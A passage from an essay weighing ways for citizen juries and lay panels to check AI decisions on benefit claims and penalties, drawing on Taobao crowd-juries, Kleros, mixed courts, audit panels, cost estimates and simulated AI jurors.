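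| Lay judges beside an AI | Two or more citizens and the AI | The file and the claimant | Outvote the AI | Only with human judges |
| Blocking panel | Twelve citizens drawn by lot | A penalty before it takes effect | Stop it without giving reasons | Only as the criminal jury |
| Audit or rule-setting panel | A dozen or more citizens, for days or weeks | A random sample of cases, or proposed settings | Demand corrections or recommend rules | As advice on rules |

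### A right to a jury instead of the AI

People could have the right to refuse the AI and have a jury of citizens decide their case from the start. This would protect them from a model that a government had captured or configured badly, because the jury would never use it. It would also help someone whose case depends on a fact outside the file. It would do little for people who can't wait or don't know they have a choice.

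Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, has offered a similar choice since 2012. If a seller refuses a refund, the buyer can take the dispute either to Taobao's staff or to a jury of other users. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, studied 618,329 of these disputes from June 2016 to February 2018. In total, 155,520 volunteers cast 6.2 million votes, about ten per case. They read the evidence without knowing the parties' names and voted without discussing it. In most cases, the first side to get seven votes won, and half of those cases were over within 73 minutes. Taobao's staff usually took three or four days.

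Sellers complained that the juries, made up mostly of buyers, were biased against them. Jurors who were sellers were indeed about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller in the same case. The gap was as large as 23 points among complete beginners, but it shrank by 95% as jurors reached the median level of experience. Kwan and colleagues estimate that this bias changed the result in no more than 2% of cases.

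Bigger panels would not have helped much. In a simulation, raising the winning total from seven votes to 16 would have reduced the number of cases that bias decided by only 4–17%, partly because larger panels drew in more beginners. It could also have doubled the time each case took.

Taobao's jurors also tended to have far more experience than ordinary jurors. The most active 10% cast over 90% of the votes, and the median vote came from someone who had judged more than 10,000 cases. Liu reports in *You Be the Judge* that jurors may take up to 40 cases a day, so judging that many would take at least 250 days. These frequent jurors are more like England's volunteer magistrates than like the jurors who acquitted William Penn. Taobao shows that practised amateurs can decide quickly and with little buyer or seller bias, but it is weak evidence that a jury of newcomers could do the same.

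No one knows how often these juries were right. Kwan and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with. Fewer than 100 of the cases went to appeal, but *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) describes the verdicts as final, so some users may have thought they couldn't appeal.

Other platforms have used similar juries, with varying success. The Chinese delivery company Meituan lets users vote on whether to display a bad review that a restaurant disputes, and a majority decides if more than 11 users take part. Sixth Tone describes one case in which a customer had asked for no carrots but got them. eBay ran a court of 21 users in India from 2008 to 2011, but it invited only members who met strict conditions, and Lin reports that it had too few jurors to resolve sellers' complaints. A state can summon jurors, so it would not have this shortage, but it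 would have to pay them.

Marketplace juries are more like a volunteer customer service department than a court. They decide disputes over refunds and reviews without hearing evidence in person, and the company that runs the market also runs the jury and enforces its verdicts by transferring the money.

### Jurors who are paid to agree

Kleros, an online arbitration service, pays jurors for voting with the majority. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* explains that Kleros selects jurors at random from people who hold its digital tokens. Jurors stake tokens on each case, and those in the minority lose some of their stake to those in the majority. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes this as a Schelling game. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who want to match one another's choices but can't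 communicate tend to pick the most obvious option. The designers of such systems hope that the most obvious option in a dispute is the fair one.

Rewarding jurors for voting with the winning side may work when most of them can see the right answer, but it works badly for the one juror who has noticed something the others missed. Say she earns 10 tokens for voting with the winning side and loses 20 otherwise, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the others will uphold a mistaken refusal. She can expect to lose 14 tokens if she votes honestly and to gain 4 if she votes for the mistake.

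*Accord* (2026) describes a similar system with a partial remedy. The system compares every vote with the final ruling after any appeals, so a dissenter in an earlier round collects the losers' stakes from that round if the final ruling agrees with her. But this helps only if somebody appeals and the next panel recognizes what she noticed.

Paying jurors for agreeing with one another would be especially risky when their job is to check an AI. Jurors who expected the others to consult the same chatbot would have a financial reason to vote as it advised, even if they thought it was wrong. Taobao avoids this problem by giving jurors the same points whichever way they vote.

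Kleros is also much smaller than Taobao's system, though it has closer ties to the courts. Kleros (2025) reports that the trial version of its new platform had reached 100 cases by September 2025. The company announced a pilot with a peace court in the Argentine province of Mendoza for consumer disputes and quarrels between neighbours. In *Kleros and Decentralized Justice*, Ast reports that its jurors also resolved a complicated car accident dispute under an agreement with the province's Supreme Court. Ast runs the company, and neither account includes results showing whether the jurors decided well.

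Even supporters of Kleros would limit its use. Ast would leave simple, objective disputes to AI and complex, subjective ones to traditional methods, and use Kleros for those in between. In *Decentralised Justice*, Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026) see it as a complement to AI in the courts, not a substitute for courts. It is also unclear whether national courts would enforce Kleros rulings under the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign arbitration awards, because the rulings don't come from any particular country.

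### A lay panel that hears appeals

A lay appeal panel would suit Marit better than a jury that replaced the software, because most people would still get a quick decision and only those who objected would need the panel. Three citizens and a legal adviser would look at her payslips, add up her pay again, and order the agency to pay her. They would give short written reasons so the agency could look for similar cases. The panel would catch missing facts and misread documents, but only for people who appeal.

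Germany's social courts and England's magistrates show that lay people can do this sort of work with professional help. Lay people can also overrule the body that runs the system. On Taobao, according to Lin, juries hear appeals from sellers whom the platform has penalised for breaking its rules. Liu reports that feedback from jurors led Taobao to adjust more than 140 of its policies in 2013 alone. By contrast, the Australian department that ran Robodebt treated each tribunal ruling as if it concerned only one person.

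In most appeals, lay people wouldn't have to assess the technical system, which critics may say they can't do. A person can add up twelve payslips without understanding a language model, just as a juror can decide whether a driver was speeding without understanding the car's engine. In American trials, judges and juries disagreed no more often in complicated cases than in simple ones.

The objection is much stronger if Marit claims that the software treats people with foreign names worse. Three citizens can't learn that from her file. They would need someone to rerun her case under a different name and test many other cases. The panel could include an expert. Hans and colleagues report that Norway lets professional judges appoint expert lay judges in complex cases of economic crime. But the two remaining citizens might defer to a software engineer as readily as lay judges defer to professional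 judges. It would be safer to have the engineer testify, so that both sides could ask questions, and leave the vote to the citizens.

The AI may also prepare the evidence that the panel reads. If its summary lists eleven months of pay and a total, the panel will probably overlook the month that the AI missed. The panel should hear from Marit first, then read the original documents, and read the AI's reasons last. That is practical for a benefit claim but not for a fraud case with 40,000 pages, where somebody has to choose what the panel reads. Each side could use its own AI to pick documents, so that no single system controls the selection.

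### Lay judges who vote beside an AI

In a mixed court with an AI, two citizens and the software would have one vote each. The citizens would win whenever they agreed, so giving the software a vote would be the same as making it the tie-breaker when they disagreed.

This could easily make decisions worse. If the software is right in 95% of cases, each citizen is right in 70%, and their errors are independent, the court will be right in only 89%. Each citizen would have to be right in about 81% of cases for the court to match the software alone. Citizens can improve decisions where the software lacks an important fact. If the software is right in only 60% of claims that involve late pay reports, and citizens who question the claimant are right in 85%, the mixed court will be right in about 88%. An agency would do better to seat citizens only in the kinds of case where audits have found the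 software weak.

These figures depend on the citizens making up their own minds, but lay judges often don't. In the Argentine province of Córdoba, eight citizens sit with three professional judges, and the presiding judge votes only to break a tie. The citizens could easily outvote the professionals, but Hans and colleagues report that over three-quarters of verdicts are unanimous. It isn't clear how much of that agreement comes from good arguments and how much from pressure. When the two groups disagree, the citizens tend to be more lenient.

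An AI might dominate a lay panel more than a judge would, because it can answer every objection immediately and never gets tired. But panel members might find it easier to disagree with an AI, since they don't have to be polite to it or worry about working with it again the next day.

Hans and colleagues explain that juries that vote at the start tend to split into camps, while those that discuss the evidence first are likely to remember more of it. Announcing the AI's verdict at the start would probably have much the same effect as an early vote, so the citizens should discuss the case and record their votes before anyone sees the AI's verdict.

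The court could also take away the AI's vote. In 2016 Belgium added professional judges to the juries that decide its most serious criminal trials, but gave the judges no vote. An AI could have a similar role, explaining the law and doing calculations when the citizens ask.

Telling jurors what could change an AI's result could also help them think about doubt. Chakravarti argues that an AI measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must consider what kind it is, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. Being told that one missing payslip could reverse the result helps them judge this, but a confidence score of 88% doesn't.

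### A panel that can block a decision without giving reasons

Sutherland's "kill switch" would let citizens stop a decision without explaining why. It makes sense only for decisions that take something away, such as fines, benefit cuts and demands for repayment. Twelve citizens would see the proposed penalty and hear from the person affected, and the penalty would lapse if seven voted against it. The panel would be most useful when software applies a rule correctly but the result is absurd or cruel.

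Taobao's users have made at least one decision of this kind. The site sold a well-known Japanese brand of baby bottle called Doctor Betta and an inferior Chinese imitation called Betta. The imitator had legally registered its name, so Taobao hesitated to remove the product and asked its users to decide, in an experiment with panels of 800 to 1,000 jurors. Liu reports that they voted to remove the imitation.

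The main objection to unexplained vetoes is that panels would treat like cases differently, while software would treat them the same. Imagine that exactly half the public thinks a certain kind of debt is unfair. If panels of twelve need seven votes to block collection, about 39% of people with identical debts will escape and 61% will have to pay, depending only on who was on the panel.

However, officials can learn from vetoes even if jurors don't explain them. If panels block 39% of debts based on average income and 3% of all other debts, the problem is the averaging. A law could require the agency to suspend any type of penalty that panels block unusually often, and to defend it in public before using it again. The agency would then reopen the cases of people who had already paid, which would remove much of the unfairness.

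A panel like this can also be prejudiced, as the jury that acquitted Emmett Till's killers was. If it can only block penalties, it can't punish anyone, but it could still spare people it likes and let the same penalty stand for people it dislikes. The agency should therefore publish how often the panel vetoes penalties for each group. It should also exclude the panel from decisions that protect someone else, such as an order that keeps a violent man away from his former wife.

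Governments may not tolerate vetoes for long. According to Hans and colleagues, Uruguay abolished its jury system after more than 50 years because the public objected when a jury acquitted a prominent businessman. A blocking panel that never angered anyone would avoid this risk, but it would probably block few decisions.

The volume of decisions is a more immediate problem. Robodebt could raise 20,000 debts a week. If each panel of 12 citizens heard ten cases a day, reviewing every debt would have taken 400 panels, or 4,800 people, sitting all week. Panels could instead hear only the cases where someone asks for one, but they would then miss people who don't ask, just as appeals do.

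### A citizens' panel that audits cases or sets the rules

An audit panel of citizens chosen by lot would re-decide a random sample of finished cases, using the original documents and, if necessary, a phone call to the claimant. The panel could require the agency to correct a fault and reopen similar cases. Like other audits, this would catch common faults even when nobody appeals, but it would usually miss rare ones.

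Experienced case workers are better than most citizens at finding errors in arithmetic or law, so an agency shouldn't use citizens for that alone. Citizens are more useful for noticing results that insiders have come to accept. If the software refuses a woman who spent two months nursing her father, a case worker may correctly mark the decision "no error" because the rule makes no exception for carers. A panel of citizens might agree that the software followed the rule but still tell legislators that the rule is unfair. Somebody outside the agency should choose the sample of cases for review, because officials could leave out embarrassing ones.

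A second kind of panel would help choose the settings before the software handles any claims. Some evidence suggests that citizens can do this without knowing how to build such a system. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries of 18 people each. Over five days, the jurors considered AI systems that were either more accurate or easier to explain. They preferred accuracy for two medical uses, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

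A citizens' jury of this kind is more like a small parliament than a court. It hears from experts and discusses a policy but doesn't decide individual cases, and these two juries could only give advice. A panel for Marit's agency might decide, for instance, that a person should look at every claim that falls less than 10% below the threshold.

Taobao has gone further by letting users vote on its rules. From June 2015 to February 2017, they voted on 42 proposals, each of which received over 10,000 votes. But Liu points out that Taobao decides which rules to put to a vote and offers only less important ones. In Lin's study of rule changes in 2021, users had just eight days to comment in 86% of cases. Of 135 revisions that Taobao published after consulting users, 132 passed after a single round of consultation, and Lin found no evidence that opposition had ever led Taobao to drop a proposal.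 Taobao doesn't publish failed proposals, so there may have been some, but Lin doubts that it values criticism much.

An agency's panel could become a formality in the same way. It would be harder to ignore if it could choose some of its own topics and the agency had to answer each recommendation publicly within, say, three months. Audit panels can become careless too. An outside body could mix cases with known errors into the sample, as agencies can do with paid reviewers, and publish how many of the errors the panel found.

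### What would lay panels cost?

A panel of 12 that hears ten cases in a six-hour day can spend 36 minutes on each and uses 1.2 juror-days per case. The costs below assume $200 per juror-day for pay, rooms and staff, which is a guess. The agency from the earlier examples refuses 230,000 claims a year.

| Cases the panels hear | Juror-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of 1,000 | 1,200 | $240,000 |
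| Appeals against 5% of the agency's refusals (11,500) | 13,800 | $2.8 million |
| All of the agency's refusals (230,000) | 276,000 | $55 million |
| One million decisions | 1.2 million | $240 million |

The audit is cheap for a large agency, and 120 citizens could finish it in two weeks. But hearing a million cases would take 240,000 citizens a week each. A panel would also cost $240 per case, while the case worker in the earlier example rereads the file and calls the claimant for $60, so the case worker is probably better value for routine refusals.

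Smaller panels would save a lot of jurors' time. Three citizens could hear each case first and send it to twelve others only if they disagreed. If they split on a fifth of 1,000 cases, this would take 540 juror-days, compared with 1,200 if twelve jurors heard every case. Kwan and colleagues simulated a related method for Taobao, in which beginners handled cases where the first votes were lopsided and experienced jurors handled the close ones. In the simulation, this reduced the effect of buyer and seller bias by at least 40%.

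Published estimates of the number of jurors needed can be far too low. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) calculates that Reddit, with 108 disputes an hour, would need 569 jurors if each dispute took 21 people half an hour and each juror worked two hours a day. But the calculation matches one hour's disputes with a full day of each juror's work. Reddit would need about 13,600 jurors to handle a full day's disputes.

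### Simulating jurors instead of seating them

Software that predicts how citizens would vote could cut the cost to almost nothing. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a system to identify toxic online comments. Ordinary classifiers are trained on the majority's labels, so their outputs tend not to reflect minority views. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. A user chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system draws matching labellers, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up.

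Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries that gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as the original data implicitly did. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system also predicted individuals' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Every classifier gives some people's opinions more weight than others', and this system makes that choice visible. It can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. But the moderators could choose any jurors they liked, whereas real courts draw jurors by lot to stop officials from picking them. An agency could try different simulated juries until one approved its refusals.

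Newer systems imitate juries in real disputes. For *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 online marketplace disputes, each decided by 17 users. They say finding volunteers typically takes several days per dispute, so they built AI jurors that examine the photos and videos, discuss the case over several rounds and vote. The AI jurors agreed with the users' verdicts more often than other AI systems did.

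An AI juror can agree with a human jury and still be wrong. Sellers won 62.6% of these disputes, while buyers won most cases in the Taobao study. AI jurors that learned from one set of users might therefore decide quite differently from those that learned from the other, and both would copy any prejudice their users had.

Simulated jurors also lack what makes real jurors most useful as a check on AI. They can't ask Marit why a month is missing unless someone builds them to question claimants, and even then they may miss the same things the adjudicator misses. If the agency runs them, they are not independent of it. Using them also leaves the role-reversal argument unanswered, because no citizen judges the case.

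Simulated juries could still help choose which cases real panels hear. An agency could run them on all 230,000 refusals and send citizens the 1,000 that most divided the simulated jurors. It would also have to send a random sample of the rest, to catch errors on which the simulated jurors agreed. In Marit's case, they would all see the same incomplete income register and agree that she earned too little.
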